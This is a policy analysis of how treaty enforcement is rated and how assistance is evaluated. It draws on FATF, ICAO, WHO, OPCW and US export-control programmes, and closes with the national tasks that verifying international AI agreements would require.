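By December 2021, FATF and the regional bodies had published evaluations of 120 jurisdictions. The table gives the share of satisfactory ratings.

| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

FATF describes the 76 percent in its summary as a share of countries, but the note to its chart suggests it is an average across ratings. If so, a typical country did well on about 30 of the 40 recommendations but only two of the 11 outcomes.

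The figures probably exaggerate the gap. FATF updated the technical ratings, but not the effectiveness ratings, when countries changed their laws after an evaluation. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for example, these updates raised the share of satisfactory ratings from just over half to 75 percent. The two scales also have no common unit, so nobody can say whether "largely compliant" is as hard to achieve as "substantial", and a gap of 55 points doesn't mean that countries leave 55 percent of their laws unused.

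Comparing groups of countries avoids the problem of units and is better evidence that the effectiveness ratings add information. FATF members are only 12 points ahead of the other countries in technical compliance, but their share of satisfactory effectiveness ratings is three times as high. The technical ratings alone would make the two groups look fairly similar.

Ratings on particular subjects also show that more countries have adequate laws than enforce them effectively. Laws on who really owns a company are adequate in 52 percent of jurisdictions, but only 9 percent of jurisdictions are substantially effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Terrorist financing is a crime in 90 percent of countries under laws that meet FATF's requirements. Over 70 percent of FATF members investigate and prosecute it effectively, compared with 25 percent of other countries.

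The result most relevant to weapons treaties concerns proliferation financing, the raising and moving of money for weapons of mass destruction. FATF introduced its standard for this in 2012, so the fourth round was the first to assess it. Only 48 percent of FATF members and 18 percent of other countries had a satisfactory rating for preventing proliferation financing. Weak law was part of the problem here. Most countries had no legal framework for applying the UN's proliferation sanctions without delay, and only 34 percent of the 59 countries in the sample gave new UN listings legal effect without delay.

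This delay would be a useful measure for other treaties, because it requires little judgement. The Security Council's listing of a person or company and the domestic order freezing their assets are both dated, so anyone with both documents can count the days between them. But a prompt order does not guarantee that all the assets are frozen. FATF found that countries also had trouble identifying assets held by people acting on behalf of those listed.

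eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022* summarises newer results from the Council of Europe's regional body. The body's members had excellent results for some recommendations on legislation, but their effectiveness was only moderate on average. Sanctions against proliferation were among the weakest areas.

### Box-ticking, judgement and blacklists

FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without paying attention to results. Its assessment visits do seem to prompt governments to complete national risk assessments. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in FATF's sample had finished one in the year before the visit, and for over half it was their first. This left them little time to act on the findings, which FATF gives as a common reason for low effectiveness ratings.

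Countries can still box-tick when assessors rate results, by pursuing results that are easy to get. If assessors count convictions for money laundering, prosecutors can charge petty criminals with laundering their own small gains and leave professional launderers alone. FATF has changed its method so that countries can't expect a higher rating for cases that have little to do with their main risks.

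The criticism that the ratings depend on assessors' judgement is harder to answer. The line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory falls between achieving an outcome "to a large extent" and achieving it "to some extent", and two competent teams could put the same country on different sides of it. FATF has responded by making the method clearer and more structured, with revised examples of the information assessors should look for. It has also split the outcome on supervision and prevention so that banks and non-financial businesses are rated separately. These changes should help, but the only way to find out how far teams disagree is to have two of them rate the same evidence independently.

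The ratings also have consequences. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, warning others about the risk of doing business with their financial systems. Poor results can lead to a review, which may end in a listing, if a country has any of the following:

- 20 or more unsatisfactory ratings for technical compliance
- unsatisfactory ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, such as those on making terrorist financing a crime and reporting suspicious transactions
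- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two lows
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

Under these criteria, a country can't escape review just by passing laws, but a great many poorer countries also qualify for review. An average member of a regional body has satisfactory effectiveness ratings on only 14 percent of the 11 outcomes, so it falls short on nine or ten of them. If two of those ratings are low, it qualifies. FATF therefore also sets priorities. It may, for example, review only countries whose money supply exceeds $5 billion, which excludes some very small economies.

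The objection is that a listing can make foreign banks wary of a country that has few trained investigators and can't quickly produce better results. FATF answers that the pressure works. By 2022 it had publicly identified more than 80 countries, and more than 60 of them had made the necessary changes and left the process. That is good evidence that listing gets governments to do what FATF asks, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering. FATF has nevertheless made a concession in the procedures it adopted for the next round, which are meant to direct its lists at the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system and to support those with low capacity (FATF, 2022).

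FATF's fifth round of evaluations began in 2024 and puts more weight on results. Assessors get an extra month to identify a country's main risks, and they re-examine technical compliance only where the country has changed its legal or institutional framework. Each country receives a short list of priority actions and has three years to complete all or most of them. If it fails, FATF sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. Evaluations should take place about every six years.

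The list of actions may be more useful than the ratings to someone evaluating assistance, because it is specific enough to check. Ratings from the two rounds will be hard to compare because FATF has redefined several of the outcomes.

### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how governments supervise aviation since 1999. Its auditors assess the authority that licenses pilots and inspects airlines, so its scores are closer to a rating of a single national authority than FATF's are. By the end of 2024, they had audited 187 of ICAO's 193 member states.

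The audits cover eight "critical elements". Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. As with FATF, a state that can't produce enough evidence fails the question.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for the 159 states with at least one audit or follow-up check under the current system.

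| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| 3. A funded and staffed authority | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
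| 7. Surveillance, including inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

ICAO calls the last three elements "implementation". In 2014, the simple average of the first five elements was 1.5 points higher than the average of the last three. By 2024 the difference was 7.4 points, because the first five had risen by an average of 9.6 points and the last three by 3.7. States have improved their laws and institutions faster than their use of them, so an index that covered only the first five elements would have overstated states' progress.

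The largest gain was in qualified staff and the smallest in resolving safety problems, which would disappoint a donor who had paid for training in the hope of better enforcement. But the staff element covers qualification requirements, training and training records, so a state can improve on it before its inspectors do anything differently.

Licensing scores close to regulations, so the results don't split simply between law and practice. A likely reason is that an airline can't fly without a certificate, so it applies for one and the authority has to respond. No one applies for an inspection, so the authority has to plan it, pay for it and then insist that the airline fix what the inspector finds. Someone assessing a chemical weapons authority might expect the same pattern, with licences in better order than inspections.

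The differences between regions are the strongest evidence that practice needs its own score.

| Region, 2024 | Aviation law | Surveillance | Resolution of safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and the North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central Africa scores almost the same as Europe on aviation laws, but its average score for resolving safety problems is only half as high.

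The scores for practice still depend partly on paperwork. ICAO's standards require "documented" processes for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems, so a good manual may earn some of the marks. ICAO reviews some improvements from its headquarters, mainly those in laws, regulations, policies and procedures, but it has to see others on site.

ICAO's scores can fall as well as rise, which makes them more believable than a count that almost always rises. When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before, it found 50 cases of improvement, averaging 21 points, and 39 cases of decline, averaging 15. ICAO takes this to mean that states tend to improve with each audit. For 2022 to 2024 alone, however, ICAO (2025) reports 25 increases averaging 11 points and 17 decreases averaging 17, so on balance the scores fell very slightly. Some of these changes may be due to new questions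 or different auditors.

More recent results are similar. ICAO put the global average at 69 percent for 2025 and named the same three weaknesses: surveillance, staffing and the resolution of safety problems.

Better scores are difficult to link to fewer crashes. An ICAO chart shows that fatal accidents fell after the audits began, even though traffic grew. But ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed, and the chart can't separate their effects. Accidents also can't show which authorities are good at their jobs, because a weak authority can go for years without a fatal one. Scheduled commercial aviation had only four fatal accidents in 2025, so almost every state had none. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people.

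### Self-reported and external health scores

Disease outbreaks are more common than plane crashes, and COVID-19 tested every country at about the same time. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had two sets of ratings when the pandemic began. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the international spread of disease, require every state to report each year on its capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, which it scores itself.

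After the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, WHO added the voluntary Joint External Evaluation. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* describes how foreign experts chosen from a WHO list fill in a standard template after the government holds its own consultations. More than 100 countries, mostly low- and middle-income, had completed an evaluation by 2021.

Scores in both systems run from level 1 to level 5. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, converted them to a 100-point scale on which one level equals 20 points. They compared 1,445 pairs of scores on matching subjects from 93 states that had done both assessments in the same year. On average, the states scored themselves 13.2 points, or about two-thirds of a level, higher than the external evaluators did.

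The difference shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. In the last period, the average scores differed significantly on only three of 28 subjects. One was the work of the national focal point, the office that deals with WHO and so resembles a national authority under a weapons treaty.

The convergence has several possible explanations. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, emphasise improvements to the two questionnaires. Governments may also have become more candid, perhaps because they had already seen an outsider's score. The countries also differed between periods, and the last period included only 22 external evaluations, too few to rule out moderate differences on any one subject.

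The two scores are also less independent than they look. According to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, Sierra Leone's officials meet for two or three days each year, with support from WHO and other partners, to agree on the country's self-assessment. At the same workshop they score the country with the external evaluation's questionnaire, although external evaluations take place only every four or five years. Rehearsing the external evaluation in this way would bring the two scores closer together even if neither became more accurate.

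### Did the scores predict how countries coped with COVID-19?

Early comparisons did not link higher ratings to better COVID-19 results. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* covers 96 countries and adjusts for other national characteristics. Countries with higher external scores reported more infections per million people, and the scores were not associated with the share of patients who died.

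One explanation is that better-prepared countries tested more and so found more COVID-19 cases. A country that misses half its COVID-19 deaths will seem to have coped better than one that records them all. Counts of the violations an authority catches have the same problem.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* describes an attempt to correct for this. It compares the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a ranking that includes measures from WHO's external evaluations, with death rates 300 days after each country's first case, holding national income constant. A ratio below 1 in the table means that better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

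| Death rate | Ratio for each 10% increase in the index | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

Age matters because COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, and many of the best-prepared countries have old populations. After both adjustments, each 10 percent increase in the index was associated with a death rate about 10 percent lower at 300 days. But the interval reaches 1.00, so the evidence for any benefit is borderline. The evidence was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84. The result also depends on how well the researchers estimated the deaths countries missed.

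The date chosen for the comparison can even reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (−0.55). The sample was small, and vaccines had become available by the last date. A researcher who chose the date after seeing the data could report that high scores went with higher death rates, lower death rates or neither.

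*The role of universal health coverage and global health security nexus*, a separate analysis of African countries, found no association between health-security scores and COVID-19 infections or deaths. It also cites earlier research in which external evaluation scores correlated at 0.85 with a measure of general health coverage. With a correlation that high, the scores may mostly identify countries with good health systems, and the effect of preparing for pandemics would be hard to isolate statistically.

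Another difficulty is that countries volunteering for evaluation may differ from the rest, as *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* warns in its analysis of data from 91 countries. The paper adds that WHO designed the evaluations to help each country find its own weaknesses, not to compare countries.

Bishowkarma and colleagues cite research that found no clear association between COVID-19 outcomes and either self-reported or external evaluation scores. However, *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of outbreaks between 2010 and 2016, before external evaluations were widespread, that did find an association. Self-reported scores that were 10 percent higher were associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer outbreak events that crossed borders. A biased score can still be informative if the countries that rate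 themselves higher are better prepared.

These studies don't show that the ratings are worthless, because pandemic deaths are only indirectly related to what the ratings measure. Deaths depend on political decisions, public trust and the age of the population, as well as on laboratories and surveillance. A fairer test is whether countries with high scores for surveillance have better surveillance. The study of missing data did find that better-prepared countries had more complete records of infections and deaths, which a good surveillance system should produce. Anyone testing a rating of treaty enforcement should likewise compare it with a measure of the authority's own work, such as how long it takes to answer queries or how it performs in planted tests, rather than with the number of chemical attacks in the country.

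### Who should do the rating

A treaty body that wants to rate enforcement can let states rate themselves, ask other governments to do it, or employ its own assessors. The choice affects how much the ratings cost, how candid they are, and whether states agree to take part.

Self-rating is by far the cheapest method, and every state can do it every year. But an evaluator can't correct the health scores by simply subtracting the 13-point bias, because the bias isn't the same everywhere. The average difference was 8 points in WHO's European region and 23 in its South-East Asia region, although part of that gap reflects when countries did their evaluations. The difference was also largest for countries with middling scores, where a donor would most like to see whether assistance is working.

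A weakness of peer review is that the assessor's own government will be assessed later, which gives both sides a reason to be lenient. FATF's results suggest that peer review can still produce critical ratings, since only 21 percent of its effectiveness ratings were satisfactory. FATF members have agreed to a common method, and a country that refuses to let its results be published on time can face a review for that reason alone. The OPCW and the 1540 Committee have no comparable way to apply pressure, so their peer reviews would probably be more lenient. The reviews that states have held under resolution 1540 are voluntary.

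Professional assessors should be more consistent, but they are expensive. ICAO carried out 36 full safety audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, auditing all 193 members once would take 16 years, so it chooses states partly by risk and carries out smaller checks between full audits. Even this depends on voluntary contributions and on experts lent for short periods, who came from 31 states and the European aviation safety agency in those three years. WHO's external evaluations needed money from the Gates Foundation to cover their administrative costs.

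Consent is a problem even for well-established audits. States postponed ten of ICAO's safety activities in those three years. In ICAO's separate aviation security programme, states asked to postpone about 30 percent of audits, often too late for ICAO to visit another state instead. An advisory group recommended that states pay the costs of late cancellations and that ICAO respond to repeated delays with increasingly serious measures. ICAO reports that its latest audit manual deals with both recommendations.

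For a body like the OPCW, it is probably most practical to keep annual self-reports and send assessors to a few states each year, with some chosen at random rather than from volunteers. Like ICAO, the assessors could review laws from headquarters and use their visits for what they can't check remotely. They should also pick the inspection reports and licence files themselves, because officials asked for examples will offer their best ones. Comparing the assessors' scores with the states' own would show how far to trust the self-reports from states that weren't visited.

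The members would have to approve such a scheme, and they may insist on keeping the results confidential. ICAO does this with its most sensitive findings, called "significant security concerns", which it posts only on a secure website. At the end of 2024, 11 states had a total of 24 unresolved concerns of this kind. Confidentiality may make officials more willing to open their files, but it prevents outside evaluators from seeing the results. A donor can still see them if it makes access to the full report a condition of its assistance.

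## Finding out whether the assistance made the difference

A national authority can do well in an audit or a planted test for reasons unrelated to the help it received from donors. Its government may have hired better staff, or a trading partner may have demanded stricter controls. To credit the assistance, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

The figures that treaty bodies publish do little to show whether assistance made the difference. In 2024, OPCW staff ran 97 capacity-building activities and programmes for 2,765 experts, or about 14 experts for each member state. These figures measure how much training the OPCW provided, but not what the experts did afterwards.

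### From attendance to institutional change

For a course to improve an authority, an official has to attend, learn something and use it at work. The office then has to adopt the new practice, so that it doesn't depend on one person. Evaluators need separate evidence for each of these steps.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A list of participants | The official already knew the material, or couldn't follow it |
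| Learning | Scores on the same test before and after the course | The official's job gives no chance to use the skill |
| Use on the job | Inspection reports or licence decisions that the official wrote some months later | The official moves to another post and nobody else can do the work |
| Institutional change | Work of the same quality by colleagues who did not attend, a written procedure and a budget | |

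Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose 100 officials attend a course and 80 learn the material. If 40 of those 80 are still in a relevant post a year later, and half of those 40 use what they learned, the course has changed the work of 20 people.

The OPCW does collect some evidence of learning. Trainers on its analytical chemistry courses set written and practical tests, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025). But the annex on evaluation contains participants' ratings of the courses, not their test scores. Participants rate the "knowledge acquired" from nil to excellent, along with things like the administrative arrangements. Even the scores wouldn't distinguish what participants learned from what they already knew, because the tests take place during and at the end of each course. Setting the same test on the first morning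 would provide a baseline at almost no cost.

The OPCW follows participants' careers to see whether they use their training on the job. Its Associate Programme, which gives chemists and engineers about two months of training, including time in a chemical plant, has taken 639 people from 124 states. Many go on to advise their national authorities, but some have joined the OPCW's own staff. These moves benefit the participants and the OPCW, but in a career record they would also look like successes for the home authority, even though it has lost a trained chemist.

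### What the OPCW's impact assessment measured

In 2025 the OPCW reported on the impact of its Chemical Safety and Security Management Programme from 2022 to 2024. Staff sent an online questionnaire to everyone who had attended the programme's activities and to national authorities.

| Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The programme was good or excellent | 94% |
| Participants | Their understanding improved significantly or very significantly | 90% |
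| Participants | They had shared what they learned with colleagues or their organisation | 96% |
| Participants | They would take part again | 98% |
| National authorities | The programme was good or excellent | 95% |
| National authorities | It had a positive impact on national capabilities or on carrying out the treaty | 86% |
| National authorities | They gave specific support, such as briefings, to get more from the programme | 75% |
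| National authorities | They had follow-up work under way or planned | 68% |

The OPCW concludes that the programme "significantly enhanced the capabilities of participants", but its survey is too weak to support that. The OPCW gives percentages without the number of people who were invited or replied, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The percentages for national authorities are all consistent with either 44 or 88 replies. If 44 authorities replied, that would be less than a quarter of the 192 states that have one, and the 86 percent who reported a positive impact would be 38 authorities, about one in five of the total. The authorities that didn't reply may have been equally pleased, but people who found a course useless are probably less likely to fill in a form about it.

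The answers are also opinions. An official can honestly report a better understanding of chemical security but never inspect a warehouse. Sharing knowledge could mean training colleagues for a week or emailing them the slides. Respondents also had some reason to answer favourably, since nearly all the participants wanted to come back. The OPCW ran both the programme and the survey, and it doesn't describe checking the answers against records or having anyone outside the organisation check them.

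Still, the survey is useful for planning courses. Thirty-six percent of the suggestions for the future were for more practical work and field visits. The less flattering answers are also more believable. Among the authorities that replied, 23 percent had no follow-up under way or planned, and if satisfied authorities were more likely to reply, the true figure is higher.

In the next survey, staff could ask each participant for one dated example of something they had done differently, such as a revised procedure or an inspection report, and then check a random sample. Even 30 checked examples would be better evidence of use on the job than several hundred ratings.

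### Export-control assistance from the United States

The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme helps other governments with export laws, licensing, border checks and advice to industry. When a country's controls met international standards, it "graduated" and stopped receiving the aid. The department measured the programme's success mainly by how many countries met the standards.

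In a 2004 review, *Export Control Assistance*, the White House budget office approved of this. The reviewers noted that a University of Georgia centre had assessed the countries' controls in 2003 and would reassess them every other year. They rated the programme "Effective", the highest rating available according to the review's public summary of the same name.

Twelve countries had graduated by the 2007 fiscal year: Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. These are the same twelve countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007. Countries that join must apply the EU's common rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, so all twelve would have needed a working licensing system even without American training. The training may have helped them build it sooner or better, but the number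 of graduates doesn't measure that.

The programme's other long-term measure was the time it took to deliver training and equipment. The White House reviewers called this an outcome, although it shows only how quickly the donor delivers. EXBS later stopped tracking it.

GAO was far less impressed than the White House and called the impact of American export-control assistance uncertain. Its *Nonproliferation* (2007) examined American efforts against nuclear smuggling networks, particularly the one run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. From fiscal year 2003 to 2006, three departments spent about $234 million on export-control assistance to 66 countries, about $175 million of it through EXBS.

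Part of the trouble was the tool that EXBS used to assess countries. GAO pointed out that it described a country's export control system without evaluating the effect of American training on it. Contractors answered a set of questions about each country, covering whether the government was committed to export controls and where its system was weak. The questions sensibly went well beyond whether a law existed, to licensing of dual-use goods and munitions, the ability to enforce the rules, and relations between government and industry.

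The State Department's guidance required an assessment of every recipient with the tool each year, but the department received assessments for only 34 countries, about 60 percent of those it funded over the four years. None of the 34 assessments contained baseline data, so officials had nothing to measure later progress against. The contractors had handed over only their results because the contract didn't require the underlying data.

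The two verdicts can be reconciled. The White House reviewers checked whether the programme had targets and outside evaluations, and it did. GAO wanted to use the evaluations to see whether countries had improved, and found that it couldn't. A donor's management system, like a recipient country's laws, can be in place without serving its purpose.

The Energy Department ran a smaller export-control programme and did better at this. It wrote a plan for every country it helped, updated the plan each year, and included the baseline data needed to measure progress. GAO did not evaluate the quality of these plans. GAO's later report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that performance measures in some of the department's nonproliferation programmes had led to overstated results.

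Even with baselines, Energy officials told GAO they could not systematically show that their help had caused the changes they saw, because sovereign governments pass their own laws for their own reasons. State Department officials said the same. When GAO asked for examples of progress, most of the answers were about law. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had drafted legislation, Singapore had amended its list of controlled goods, and Pakistan had expanded its list and passed an export-control act. The only example involving enforcement was South Korea's report that American training had led to several high-level investigations of illegal transfers.

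The search for better measures has continued. In a 2015 audit, the State Department's inspector general (State Department OIG) recommended that EXBS advisers monitor how recipients used donated equipment, and it has since closed the recommendation as implemented. Such monitoring is an easy way to check whether equipment is used on the job, and unused equipment cannot have improved detection. At EXBS's request, six undergraduates at American University (2024) wrote a report on practices and metrics for improving border security in partner countries. The programme was still running in January 2026, when the bureau responsible for it was mainly training officials in Mexico, according to State Department OIG.

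A rule for ending assistance is at least better than none. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) examined the help with nuclear technology that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members. The agency had no policy on when a country should stop receiving help, even for countries the UN classed as high-income. GAO also found limits in how the agency tracked whether results lasted.

### A baseline and a comparison group

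In a credible evaluation, the evaluator chooses a measure before the assistance begins and records it for the states that will receive help and for similar states that won't. The evaluator repeats the measurement in both groups after the assistance, and again two or three years later.

The invented figures below give the share of states that send their annual declarations on time, a basic sign of a functioning office.

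| | Before | One year after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted states | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Comparison states | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Estimated effect | | 15 points | 5 points |

After one year, the assisted states have gained 30 points. The comparison states have gained 15 without the assistance, perhaps because the OPCW introduced a simpler form. The estimate of the effect is the difference between the two gains:

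**(70 − 40) − (60 − 45) = 15 points**

A donor that looked only at its own recipients would credit its assistance with the full 30-point rise. Comparing only the later figures, 70 percent for assisted states and 60 percent for the others, would give an effect of 10 points, which is too low because the assisted states started 5 points behind.

After three years, the assisted states have slipped to 65 percent while the others have kept improving. The assisted states have now gained 25 points since the start and the others 20, so the estimated effect is only 5 points. An evaluator who stopped after one year would have reported three times the lasting effect.

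The method, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that without help the assisted states would have improved by as much as the others. Nobody can observe that directly, but figures from earlier years can make it more or less plausible. Suppose that over an equally long period before the assistance, the assisted states rose from 30 to 40 percent while the others stayed at 45. If the assisted states would have gained another 10 points on the others without help, the assistance accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

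The OPCW already has the dates of declarations, so an evaluator can reconstruct a baseline years later. Most enforcement work leaves no such central record. American agencies had this problem when GAO asked how often they had acted against nuclear proliferation. Customs officials had to search their database for keywords, and the FBI produced two conflicting sets of figures. A donor that wants to know how many suspicious shipments an assisted state stops will often have to first help that state set up a register, then wait a year for a baseline.

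### Willing states, few states and departing staff

Donors prefer governments that want help, and those governments are more likely to improve anyway. EXBS managers could recommend withholding or moving funds when a country showed a lack of commitment, according to the White House review. This is a reasonable way to spend public money, but it leaves the most promising countries in the assisted group and makes the programme look more effective than it is.

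The bias can also make assistance look less effective than it is. If a donor picks the countries with the most dangerous goods and the weakest governments, those countries may improve more slowly than the comparison states even though the assistance helps.

When a donor chooses states because they have just done badly, some will have had an unusually bad year and will recover without help. A third of the states that declared their 2024 activities late were on time the next year, so a donor that had picked late states at random could expect about a third of them to improve even if its advice had no effect.

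The best comparison states are those that asked for the same help and haven't received it yet, because they are willing too. A donor that receives more applications than it can assist in one year can draw lots to decide which states go first. The rest receive help later and serve as the comparison group in the meantime. Among states with similar needs, a lottery is at least as fair as the usual negotiations, though diplomats may dislike it and a donor would be right to exclude urgent cases.

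States that receive no help at all are nearly impossible to find. In the year to August 2025, the OPCW's programmes on the peaceful uses of chemistry alone trained people from 122 member states. So in practice, an evaluator compares states that took part in a particular programme with states that received the usual amount of training, which measures the effect of the extra help.

The small number of states is a harder problem to solve. Suppose each group in the example has 20 states. The number on time rises from 8 to 14 in the assisted group and from 9 to 12 in the other. If three of those 14 states had missed the deadline, the estimated effect would be zero. A standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval at roughly −10 to +40 points, even assuming that no state went from punctual to late. With 200 states in each group, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 23 points, but the OPCW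 has only 193 members.

An evaluator can learn more from the same states by measuring how many days late each one is, rather than just counting how many are on time. That count doesn't change when a state goes from six months late to one week late. Several years of data before and after the assistance also help, because one bad year then matters less.

Laboratory assistance is probably the easiest kind to evaluate in this way, because the OPCW's proficiency tests already independently score laboratories with and without mentors. Comparing the two groups is essential because most laboratories that took both of the latest tests improved, so a mentored laboratory's improvement alone would be very little evidence that mentoring helped.

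Staff turnover weakens both the assistance and its evaluation. If a quarter of trained officials leave their posts each year, only 42 percent remain after three years. An evaluator who interviews only those who remain will hear from the people most likely to have used the training. It is better to trace everyone on the original attendance list and to measure the office's work, regardless of who now does it.

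### Tracing one state's case

When a donor has helped only one country, or no suitable comparison exists, an evaluator can still investigate how a change came about. The evaluator lists the possible explanations, decides what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it.

One promising case is a forensic laboratory of Algeria's National Gendarmerie, which received training from a German military research institute under an OPCW programme that pairs laboratories. In April 2024 the OPCW designated the Algerian laboratory to analyse real environmental samples, which the OPCW describes as the key outcome of the project. Designation depends on test results, so it is good evidence that the chemists had become competent at the work, but it does not show how much the German institute contributed.

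The evaluator could start with the laboratory's earlier test reports. If its chemists kept making the same mistake until the German experts taught them another method, and then stopped, the training very likely mattered. If their marks were already rising before the project began, or jumped when the Gendarmerie bought a new instrument, the evidence for the training's effect is weaker. The chemists could probably say where they learned each method, and their written procedures should confirm this. The evaluator should also check whether the laboratory has kept its designation, because the OPCW's list for March 2026 appears to include no laboratory in Africa.

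South Korea's investigations are worth tracing in the same way. The claim in GAO's report is third-hand, since Korean officials told American officials, who told GAO. The case files would show who noticed the illegal transfers, whether that person had attended the training, and whether the course had taught the clue that gave the transfers away. An officer who acted on a tip from a foreign intelligence service might have opened the same investigation without any training.

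Dates can rule out assistance as the cause of a law, but they seldom prove that it was the cause. Pakistan passed its export-control law in 2004, while it was receiving American help. But that year A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network also became a public scandal and the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, so the government had strong reasons to act even without the help. Drafts of the law could show what the advisers added. If a section on goods in transit appeared only after a workshop on that subject, the advisers may have improved the law even if they didn't bring it about.

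Tracing one case can't establish the average effect of assistance in other countries. Donors also tend to offer their successes for study, though they would often learn more from disappointing cases. For example, if trained customs officers can recognise a restricted chemical but can't open a container without a magistrate's permission, another course on recognising chemicals would waste money.

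## What a state would have to do to verify AI activity, and what is counted now

At the start of December 2026, no treaty in force required states to verify AI activity on their territory. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires governments to oversee AI at home and report to one another, but not to find data centres or check which models developers train. Any list of a national AI authority's tasks therefore has to come from researchers' proposals. A donor who wants to know how ready a state is will mostly find counts of strategies, laws and offices.

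### What governments agreed in 2026

In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider creating an international body for the most advanced AI. It would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The statement also says that countries in every region should have access to the expertise needed to judge the technology, which would require capacity-building. But it commits no one to creating the body or building that capacity. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The EU's technology commissioner has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

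In their own talks, the United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Officials also discussed an emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

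The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way for one side to check the other's compliance.

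The year's other agreements are voluntary. Eighty-eight countries signed the Delhi Declaration in February, but Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that holdouts including the United States joined only after negotiators made it explicitly non-binding. In September, six American companies signed a White House accord under which outside auditors would assess their safety controls. The accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could prove that a company had broken its promise. A former US investment-screening official objects to this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

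### The host state's tasks

Two technical papers outline the work a treaty might require. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use. Much of what the papers propose would need a national authority, though neither sets out that authority's duties.

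The table divides this work into seven tasks. The last column is an estimate, because no state has yet had to do all seven.

| Task | What it would involve | Could a small authority do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres and AI chips | Searching planning, grid and import records | Alone for large sites, with outside help for hidden or small ones |
| Collect declarations | Making operators report their sites, chips and main uses | Alone, if the law requires operators to answer |
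| Check the declarations | Comparing them with imports, electricity use and suppliers' records | With help from suppliers and technical analysts |
| Secure access for inspectors | Providing powers of entry, building plans and escorts | Alone for access, with experts for the inspection itself |
| Handle evidence of what the chips computed | Preserving records and judging them or passing them on | Alone for preserving and passing on; judging depends on unproven methods |
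| Protect trade secrets | Limiting who sees models, data and designs | With outside security experts |
| Act on violations | Investigating, ordering a halt and imposing penalties | Alone, if it has the evidence and political backing |

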